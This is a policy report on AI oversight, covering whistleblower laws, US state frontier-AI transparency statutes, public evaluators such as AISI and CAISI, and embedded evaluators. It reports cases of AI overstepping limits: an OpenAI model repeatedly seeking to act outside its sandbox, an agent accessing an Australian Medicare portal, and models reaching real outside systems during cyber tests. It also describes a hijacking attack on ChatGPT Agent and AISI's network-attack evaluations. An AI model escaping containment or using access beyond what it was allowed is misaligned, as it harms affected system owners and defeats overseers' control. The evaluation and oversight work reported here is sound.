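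Two years later, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) describe much the same problem in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. AI companies rely on outsiders for a large share of serious testing, they write, but a company can revoke an invited tester's access. Researchers who test systems uninvited risk a ban or a lawsuit, "with no company offering them real protection". Sayidali, Ganz and Koch accept that breaking the terms of service can be a fair reason to cut someone off, but they worry that a company will apply those terms when a researcher finds something inconvenient.

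Safe harbours fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view especially well, because they would produce evidence about products in public use from researchers the developer did not choose. They help less with the main danger AI 2027 warns about, because outside researchers cannot test a model that a company keeps to itself, so information about it has to come from someone inside the company.

### Kokotajlo's exit from OpenAI

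Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI in April 2024 showed how a company could discourage its staff from speaking out. According to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a non-profit that supports AI whistleblowers, OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign an agreement that permanently barred them from criticising the company in public. Those who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, risked losing their vested equity, the shares they had already earned.

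Kokotajlo refused to sign. On 11 May he wrote in an online comment that the equity at stake was about 85% of his family's net worth, which journalists put at $1.7 million to $2 million. OpenAI seems to have used the agreement since 2017. Companies appear to have faced very little scrutiny of such terms because the agreement also prohibited people who signed from mentioning that it existed. Kokotajlo could talk about it because he hadn't signed.

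Vox published an investigation on 17 May, and OpenAI changed its position within days. The company told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not do so. It promised to drop non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers, and to release former employees from existing terms unless those terms bound both sides. Kokotajlo kept his equity. AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed the old agreements, but only five had said publicly that OpenAI had released them.

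Kokotajlo was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined OpenAI. Although he could say publicly that he had lost confidence in the company, he could not disclose its secrets to prove his point.

Other companies have since changed their terms too, though unevenly. Anthropic removed non-disparagement clauses from its standard severance agreements in 2024. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, now scores whether such agreements can prevent safety-related whistleblowing. In the January 2026 scores that AIWI reports, Anthropic got 10 out of 10, OpenAI and Google got 7, and Meta, xAI and three Chinese companies got 0. OpenAI was the only major AI company to have published its whole whistleblowing policy.

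### Reporting a danger that breaks no law

Kokotajlo left OpenAI because he thought it was investing far too little in alignment and would not behave responsibly around the arrival of AGI, but no law required it to invest more. In June 2024 he and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", arguing that "ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity".

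Bullock and Arnold (2025) illustrate the gap with a hypothetical case in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*. A company trains a new model that beats its rivals on many benchmarks. During a routine safety test, its evaluators find that with a little coaxing the model will plan and carry out cyberattacks that could cripple critical infrastructure and cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. Under pressure to release something competitive, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think anyone could bypass, publicly misrepresents the test results, and releases the model.

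It is unclear whether the company has broken any law. Some US criminal laws are so broad that a prosecutor might find a charge after a disaster, but an employee has to decide beforehand whether to report the company. When Bullock and Arnold wrote, the most important protection for staff at frontier companies was California's general whistleblower statute, which covers only reports of legal violations. An employee who confidentially told the right government agency about the test results could have lost their job and had no clear legal remedy.

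California's SB 53 has since narrowed the gap. Large developers must now follow the safety frameworks they publish, so breaking a promise in one can break the law, and employees who report it are protected. Otherwise, as Sayidali and colleagues point out, SB 53 protects an employee only if the reported risk is "catastrophic", meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The attacks in the hypothetical case would cause only tens of millions of dollars in damage, so unless they also killed or injured more than 50 people, the employee would need to report a broken promise to be protected.

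### The federal whistleblower bill

Six senators, three from each party, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, led by Chuck Grassley, the Republican chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee. The bill would protect people who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, without requiring them to identify a broken law. It would also protect people who report security weaknesses that might let a foreign government or criminals steal a company's model. Federal employees have had a similar protection for decades, and railway workers are protected when they report hazardous conditions.

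The bill would make it unlawful for a company to punish a worker for making a protected report, and workers could not waive that protection by contract. They could sue in federal court even after signing an arbitration clause, and could win double back pay and legal costs. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) adds that the bill covers independent contractors and former employees, allows six years to file a claim, and offers no financial reward. By contrast, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, has paid whistleblowers more than $2.2 billion since 2012, according to Bullock and Arnold. This suggests that insiders are a valuable source of information even in an industry with many other disclosure rules.

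The bill would have done little for Kokotajlo, whose case inspired it. He wanted to keep the right to criticise OpenAI in public, and his worry was about a technology that did not yet exist. Bullock and Arnold note that the bill protects reports made within the company or to suitable government officials, but not to journalists or campaign groups, and that it probably would not cover fears about highly speculative future harms. There is a good reason for these limits, since a looser law might let a disgruntled employee pass trade secrets to a competitor.

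Sayidali and colleagues consider the bill the strongest proposal available, but want Congress to fix three gaps before passing it. One fix would ban companies from imposing gag agreements. The current text only stops companies from enforcing them, which helps in court but doesn't help a researcher who is deciding whether to call a regulator and doesn't know that the agreement can't be enforced. The SEC already has such a ban, Rule 21F-17, and one case under it in the 2024 fiscal year ended in an $18 million penalty.

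They also want the bill to cover unpaid outside testers and to list the loss of equity as unlawful retaliation. Many AI companies are private, so employees can often sell their shares only when the company arranges a sale. A company could exclude a critic from the next sale without firing them or taking back any shares. A court might decide that the bill covers this, or it might find the value of the shares too speculative. Double back pay would not make up for the loss, because it is based on lost wages, and someone who resigned, as Kokotajlo did, has none.

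The bill has stalled. It went to the Senate's health and labour committee, and 22 groups wrote to the chairman in support, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office. In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending in November and will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January.

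### What the enacted laws require

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 and called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow it closely. The European Union's AI Act takes a somewhat different approach, in which developers give more information to a regulator and less to the public.

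| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations; most duties start at $500 million in yearly revenue | Nearly the same | Nearly the same | All providers; extra duties above 10²⁵ operations |
| What is published | Safety framework; report with each new model | Safety framework; report with each new model | The same, plus audit results | Summary of training data; safety documents go mainly to the regulator |
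| Incident reporting | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | "Without undue delay" |
| Independent audits | None required | None required | Every year | None in the Act itself, though developers must test their models |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for reports of catastrophic danger or breaches of the law | General state law, which covers more than illegal acts | Protection and confidential reporting channels | General EU protection for reports of breaches |
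| Maximum penalties | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Fines, with a separate maximum for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 | 2 August 2025; fines from August 2026 |

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations applies to the calculations used to train a model. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would take about 116 days to reach it. Few companies train models on that scale, and even fewer also have $500 million in revenue. A legislature can therefore impose the rules without affecting the thousands of firms that only use AI.

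A developer's safety framework is a standing document that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and the report released with each new model describes how the developer applied that framework. In Illinois, the framework must also cover the developer's internal use of its own models. Large developers must send the state's emergency management agency regular summaries of their risk assessments for such use (Illinois Senate GOP, *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*, 2026). This provision comes closest to addressing the concern in *AI 2027* about models that customers never see, although periodic summaries are a slow way to learn about rapid changes.

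Incident reports go to state officials, so the public may not see them immediately. In California they go to the Office of Emergency Services, according to the California Legislature's analysis, and in Illinois to the emergency agency and the attorney general. The shorter deadlines matter most if an incident is still going on, because a regulator who learns about a runaway agent within 24 hours, rather than 15 days, may be able to warn people before it harms them.

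Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audits as part of a broader shift from companies' own reports to outside verification. The shift is fairly recent. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* confirms that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires an annual outside audit, and Illinois will not require one until 2028, when SB 53 will have been in force for two years.

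Several parts of point 8 are missing from all four laws. None requires a developer to admit independent safety auditors while it is training a model, or creates a safe harbour for outside researchers. The frameworks and model reports partly cover the signatories' call for detailed reports on "how and why" a developer believes its system is safe, but a summary of a risk assessment is much less than a full safety case. There is also still no general duty to disclose new capabilities as they appear in training, the first of Kokotajlo and Ball's proposals. Developers in the three states can wait until they deploy a model to publish their report on it.

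### Federal pre-emption and the White House accord

Congress could replace the state laws with a federal one, which is known as pre-emption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that in December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws, and to withhold some broadband money from states that had them. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, responded that an executive order could not block states, while Newsom accused Trump of trying to enrich himself and his associates.

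Political pressure has had more effect than the courts so far. In February 2026 the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative. The bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and it would have given whistleblowers a right to sue. It passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia plans to bring it back.

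Proposals in Congress have moved towards the states' approach. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It combined safety frameworks, audits twice a year and fines of up to $1 million a day with a three-year block on state laws about how companies develop models. They later split up the draft and in July introduced the part on catastrophic risk as the FRONTIER Act. Saxena (2026) explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the act would require developers to publish information about their models, report incidents and submit to review by independent verification organisations. It would also stop states from adding new duties on risk transparency, audits or incident reporting, which are three of the main subjects of point 8.

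On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would make the federal rules a minimum for the states instead of a maximum. Federal law would override only weaker state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). If the federal deadline for reporting an incident were seven days, for example, Illinois could keep its 72-hour deadline, but California would have to give up its 15-day one. If a state had a shorter deadline but weaker audits, someone would have to decide whether the state or federal law protects people more.

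Trahan would also add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. This would be the first time a US transparency law covered recursive self-improvement, the main concern of "AI 2027". Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, so Trahan's version will have more support in January. But they will have 56 seats in the Senate, four short of the 60 they usually need to overcome a filibuster, and Trump can veto whatever passes. At a panel in Washington on 1 December, Fiefia was not confident that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, who wants a strong federal law, did not expect one by then either (Keith, 2026, *Panelists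 Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

The closest thing to a national policy on audits is currently a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Illinois, by contrast, will be able to fine large developers that skip their annual audit from 2028. A company that dropped its auditor under the accord would break a promise to the president, which might have consequences under this president but none under the next. The accord also leaves out whistleblowers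 and outside researchers, whom companies find hardest to manage.

### Cost, empty reports and dependent auditors

Industry groups object mainly to the cost of following many different state laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimates that pre-empting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws of every kind (CCIA counted 131 enacted in 2025 alone), so it is of very little use for judging the cost of three laws that apply to a few large developers.

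Matt Schruers, who runs CCIA, makes a better argument, which is that states may define the same product differently and that the confusion hurts small firms most. This objection is fairly weak against the frontier laws, though, because most of the duties don't apply to small firms, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the three states use the same core template. A developer that reports every incident within the shortest deadline would satisfy the timing rules in all three. Whistleblower protection is even easier to comply with, because it requires a company not to punish whistleblowers.

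A more serious worry is that the reports will be uninformative. A company can write a vague framework, follow it and reveal nothing of interest, and SB 53 lets it black out trade secrets. Akerman describes the basic approach as "buyer beware", in which the law requires disclosure and leaves the public to judge. Long reports can also omit important information. OpenAI's 81 pages on GPT-5.6 Sol didn't mention that the model had helped train another model.

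Fines may do little to change this. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company that faces the full duties in California, though under the EU's rule a company with $20 billion in revenue could owe up to $600 million. A more hopeful argument is that the measures in point 8 support one another. Employees can see omissions that readers of a published report cannot, and SB 53 protects an employee who reports that a developer has broken its framework. But a vague report gives that employee little to cite, so the argument works only if legislators also specify what a framework must contain.

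Auditors raise a different problem, because the companies they audit usually choose and pay them. An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Fiefia told the panel that Utah lawmakers were considering how to prevent such conflicts without expanding the government. Congress addressed the same conflict in financial auditing after the energy company Enron collapsed. It created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies and barred those auditors from selling their clients certain other services. Companies still pay their own auditors, so the conflict remains, but the auditors now also answer to the board.

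AI auditors also lack an agreed standard, a problem that accountants mostly solved long ago. Schruers argues that lawmakers must first define what an AI audit would measure and against which standard, and suggests starting from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. He has an interest in delay, but he is right that these definitions are missing. Without them, even a fully independent auditor can do little more than check whether a company has kept its own promises. Illinois's audit requirement begins on 1 January 2028, which leaves about thirteen months to agree on a standard.

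## Government capacity to track AI and to detect secret automated research

Audit reports and incident reports help a government only if it employs people who can understand them. Under point 9 of the joint statement in Asterisk, governments should build that expertise, and under point 11 they should watch for rapid AI progress made in secret. Officials who can't judge a released model are unlikely to notice a hidden one, so point 11 depends on point 9.

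The signatories want governments to have technical staff who track both what AI can do and how widely it is used. Data on both would also help settle the argument between the two groups. They see a role for governments in evaluating models, especially where national security is at stake, and in coordinating defences that AI companies can't build. For example, if a model becomes good at breaking into hospital networks, its developer can restrict access to it, but only the hospitals and their suppliers can fix the networks.

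### Three public bodies

Britain, the United States and the European Union each have an institution that does some of this work.

| | UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it sits | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | National Institute of Standards and Technology | European Commission |
| Main work | Tests models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards | Tests models for national security risks and helps to develop standards | Supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act |
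| Access to models | Voluntary agreements, often before release | Voluntary agreements, often before release | Legal power to demand documents and access |
| Power over a dangerous model | None | None | The Commission can restrict or withdraw it from the EU market, and can fine its developer |
| Official figures from the early years | £100 million in start-up funding (2023) | Up to $10 million from Congress (2024) | More than 125 staff (2025) |

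AISI and CAISI can see a model before the public does, but only because its developer lets them. The AI Office has the legal powers that they lack, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to back them with fines. But those powers mostly cover models that companies put on the EU market. The United States changed less in 2026. The June executive order provided only for voluntary review, and the accord that AI companies signed in September was a sign that there would be no government regulation for now, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

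Voluntary access can still be extensive. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had given outside assessors early versions of its o3 model as well as the candidates for launch. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI got early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites for its user, and found two new security flaws in it. CAISI's staff thought at first that nobody could exploit the flaws, but then they combined the flaws with a hijacking attack, which feeds an agent instructions its user never gave. The combined attack worked about half the time, and it could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*. AISI tested versions of OpenAI's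 models with some safeguards removed and sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses.

These arrangements last only as long as the company wants them to. CAISI also began without its own statute, and in October 2025 Transformer's *A deal not worth making* said a federal AI law should formally authorize it.

Public evaluators have small budgets compared with what the industry can spend. Fist and colleagues want at least $84 million a year for CAISI. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, an average of at least $400 million a year between them, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

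Official reporting is also slow. The International AI Safety Report, backed by 30 countries, first appeared in January 2025. By October it needed an early update, as its authors Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. Over those months, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from about 5% to about 25%.

### What AISI learned about Claude Mythos Preview

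Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave AISI early access. AISI had been running the same cyber tests since 2023, as the law firm Stephenson Harwood notes, so it could compare the new model directly with older ones.

One of the two kinds of test in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, none of which any model had completed before April 2025.

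A real attack combines dozens of such steps, so AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A full attack takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and averaged 22 steps across all of them. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

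The three complete attacks account for 96 of Mythos Preview's roughly 220 steps. The seven failures averaged about 18 steps, only slightly better than Opus 4.6, so much of the improvement came from the three complete attacks.

An attacker needs only one success, and at a rate of three in ten, five independent attempts would have an 83% chance of producing at least one. In a real network, though, the failed attempts might set off alarms. AISI's simulation had no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for actions that would trigger an alert. AISI therefore could not say whether the model would succeed against good defences, but concluded that it could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), and performance was still improving at that limit,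 so an attacker who used more tokens might do better.

Mythos Preview failed AISI's second simulation, Cooling Tower, which represents systems that run industrial equipment. AISI was cautious about drawing conclusions from this, because the model got stuck in the ordinary IT sections and was never really tested on the industrial ones.

Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version, which AISI tested in May, completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The rise from three to six on The Last Ones is weak evidence by itself, because with so few attempts, two equally good models would produce a gap that large in the newer one's favour almost one time in five. The Cooling Tower result is stronger evidence, since no model had completed that simulation before.

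Repeated testing also let AISI estimate how fast AI's cyber capabilities were growing. In November 2025 it estimated that they were doubling every eight months, measured by the length of task a model can complete. By February it had shortened this to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" even the faster rate, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, people planning defences would face capabilities that grow almost sixfold in a year, rather than almost threefold. It was unclear whether the latest jump was a new trend or a single event.

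According to Epoch AI, some people argued that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger, because GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and no catastrophe followed its launch. Their argument is compatible with AISI's conclusion, which covered only poorly defended networks, but it is a fair reason not to assume that test results predict real-world harm. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how humans could lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to make sure results mean much outside the settings in which researchers test a model.

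AISI published its findings with advice for ordinary organisations, such as installing security updates regularly and controlling access, and referred them to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. This is a small example of the coordination in point 9, since most organisations that need better security have no dealings with Anthropic.

### Models that stay inside the company

AISI could test Mythos Preview because Anthropic chose to give it access. Point 11 covers cases where a company keeps a model, or what the model is doing, secret.

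Many rules take effect only when a company releases a model. Developers in California, New York and Illinois can wait until release to publish their report on a model, and most duties in the EU's AI Act apply to models that a company puts on the market. Companies' own rules can have the same gap. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before deployment for models with "High" capability, and requires them during development as well only for models that reach the higher "Critical" level.

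A rule triggered by a model's release makes sense if the main danger is that customers will misuse the model. It doesn't work well for a model used mainly by the developer's own researchers, because the company could use the model to speed up its own progress and never release it. California's SB 53 partly closes this gap by requiring large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. Illinois has a similar rule, but both states rely on the developer's own account.

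Unreleased models already play a large part in AI research. The speed-up that METR found at Anthropic came from internal models, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October 2026. Peter Wildeford, whom Zvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the acceleration is visible only when these models are included. Someone looking only at public models could have argued that Mythos was a single step up and the pace was otherwise unchanged.

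OpenAI has described an unreleased model that often kept looking for ways to act outside its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, when earlier models would have stopped. Some staff had resumed using the model, with new safeguards, several weeks before the company published its account. Resuming use may well have been sensible, but outsiders could not examine the decision beforehand.

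A delay between a company's internal progress and its public releases matters more as progress speeds up. If a company's best public model is six months behind its best internal one, outsiders are missing six months of progress at the old pace, a year's worth at twice that pace, and five years' worth at ten times that pace. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen fear secrecy largely for this reason. In their scenario, the period when a government could still intervene might end before anyone outside the company knew it had begun.

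Narayanan and Kapoor expect bottlenecks to prevent anything so dramatic, but they also object to secrecy, because oversight and coordination require information no matter how transformative AI becomes. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute responding to the writer Derek Thompson, they describe voluntary evaluation before release as a fairly mild intervention that could give defenders more time to prepare. A hospital, for example, can't prepare for a new kind of attack if nobody tells it the attack is possible. Secrecy could also keep Narayanan and Kapoor from learning about self-improvement that would count against their view.

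The essay is not very optimistic about what the US government would do with the information. It blames decades of accumulating veto points and procedure for weakening the state, and criticises the lack of concrete federal action on transparency, audits and safe harbours, which both camps support.

Point 11 lists five kinds of information that should flow quickly to the public.

| Information | What outsiders could check with it |
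|---|---|
| Capability trends | Whether progress inside a company is speeding up |
| Guidelines and constraints given to models | Whose instructions a model should follow, and what it should refuse to do |
| Alignment and control techniques | Whether the protections might still work if a model were misaligned |
| Safety incidents | How those protections fail in practice |
| Evaluation results | Whether a company's claims about safety match its own tests |

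Public information can be technically correct but not very helpful. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had greatly sped up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the confidential version, the company gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher than two (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). METR read both versions and calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. It judged that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Anthropic also thought its private estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But a reader of the public version could not have told whether the speed-up was by a factor of 1.2 or 1.97.

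### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew about it in August and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists the hacking of an Australian government website among the cases that became public after the Hugging Face breach.

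The Australian government therefore heard from OpenAI at least ten weeks after the access. OpenAI had known about it for between ten days and six weeks before telling the government. Better monitoring might have shortened the part of the delay between June and August, but the rest depended on when OpenAI chose to report the access. Until then, officials had no report from OpenAI that would have prompted them to search their records or close whatever route the agent had used.

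A reporting deadline in the company's home state might not have helped. California's incident reports go to a Californian office, and they are little use to an agency in Canberra unless someone passes them on. The owner of the affected system needs to know first, wherever it is.

### Whether companies have kept their promises on embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, two days after OpenAI's report to Australia, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, independent researchers who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. They can watch a model in training and talk to the people building it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same. By late November, Anthropic had carried out a good part of its commitment and OpenAI had done much less.

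Anthropic first named Faculty, Accenture's AI business, as an evaluator before anyone had settled what it could see or publish. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR was starting to receive employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees got company computers, office space and access to internal systems similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They still cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture.

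Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories. METR can say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified. So far only METR has this level of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report but needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Zvi sets out the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

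| Evaluator | Task at OpenAI | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would catch them | Team of six for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | METR sets its own priorities, but only within that run |
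| Transluce | Assess the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Study what happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Zvi welcomes the work and calls the evaluators credible, but he argues that they have nothing like employee-level access. The projects are short, the evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal chat, and none of the four is responsible for checking whether the company follows its safety commitments. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) adds that Apollo may speak only to authorised employees whom OpenAI selects. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable, but the ban on publishing Transluce's results about internal-only models removes exactly what is requested in point 11.

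OpenAI presents the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House accord, which asks only for an independent auditor or evaluator. It has probably met that standard, but Altman had promised more. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently fired also see the terms as a retreat. The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, while two of them believed they were fired over how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Even if OpenAI is right, its remaining staff may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

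### Trade secrets, leaks and dependence

Trade secrets can limit what the public learns from outside assessments. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a November report separate from the embedded programme. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, ETV Bharat reports. His argument is stronger if "AI 2027" is right, because a recipe for faster AI research would then be one of the most dangerous things a company could publish.

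METR could disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and describe what kinds of evidence were missing. But the public still has to trust METR's judgment more than METR considers ideal. A capable government institute could help, since its staff could read the full report of about 100 pages under a legal duty of confidentiality and check the reasoning without making sensitive details public. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic compares its scheme to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. But bank examiners work for a regulator, and the banks can't choose or remove them.

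Companies also worry that evaluators will take secrets to competitors. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes two precautions under discussion in October. One would bar evaluators from working at two AI companies at once, which seems reasonable but would be hard on a field with so few experts. The other would have company employees watch evaluators work, which would make it difficult to hold the private staff interviews that METR had asked for.

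Testing AI models carries its own security risk. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside partners had found incidents in which its models went beyond the intended limits of cyber tests. Keeping all tests inside the company would not solve this, because models from OpenAI and Anthropic have also reached real outside systems during cyber evaluations (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*). These incidents are a reason to build more secure test environments, and public bodies would need money to build them.

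The last objection is that companies will capture the small organisations that are supposed to watch them. METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, but it relies on them for access. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published post. Accenture has closer ties to Anthropic, which pays for its evaluation work and runs a joint business group with it. According to Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

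A public agency has its own budget, which helps it stay independent. But if it tests models only by invitation, it may hesitate to publish harsh findings for fear of losing access to the next model, and its best staff can earn far more at the companies they test. Paying staff close to industry rates, as CFG recommends, would make those jobs less tempting. A legal right to inspect would address the fear of losing access. That right would also have to cover models in internal use, because a company could otherwise hide rapid progress by keeping its best model off the market and no longer inviting evaluators.

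## Unsolved alignment and limits on what AI may control

In point 6 of the joint statement in Asterisk, all five signatories agree that nobody has solved alignment for current AI systems. On the current trajectory, they expect AI to remain misaligned, "often in ways that aren't detected by evaluations", so inspectors who rely on tests would miss some of the misbehaviour too. They say people should therefore treat every system as possibly misaligned, and should not give any system enough power to cause a catastrophe if it is.

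Point 7 applies this to particular jobs. The signatories agree that current AI should not have autonomous control over critical systems, and they name data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies and government decision-making as extreme cases. The heading is broader than the text because it also covers "important decisions" and leaves out the word "current". The examples suggest that the signatories had much larger stakes in mind than, say, a mortgage decision that is important to the applicant.

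They also name four kinds of alignment research that deserve investment. Work on chain-of-thought monitorability examines whether people will still be able to read the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before it acts, and whether that reasoning reflects what the model does. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out what the numbers inside a model do. Scalable oversight means finding ways for people to supervise work that is too long or difficult for them to judge unaided. The science of generalisation studies how a model trained in one set of situations behaves in very different ones.

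Before signing point 6, Narayanan and Kapoor had already accepted that AI systems misbehave in everyday ways and that some leading models had shown a degree of deception, so they conceded less by signing than it might seem. They doubt that misalignment will lead to catastrophe.

### Control without alignment

In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor claim that people can control AI without aligning it, and that doing so "doesn't even seem particularly hard" and needs no scientific breakthroughs. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish an AI system's capabilities from its power, meaning its ability to change the world around it. They accept that capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but argue that a catastrophe would also require a capable system to gain great power and use it against people's interests. Alignment research tries to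 prevent the misuse of power, while Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent the system from getting it. Similarly, a bank can employ a cashier without knowing whether they are honest, as long as they can't open the vault.

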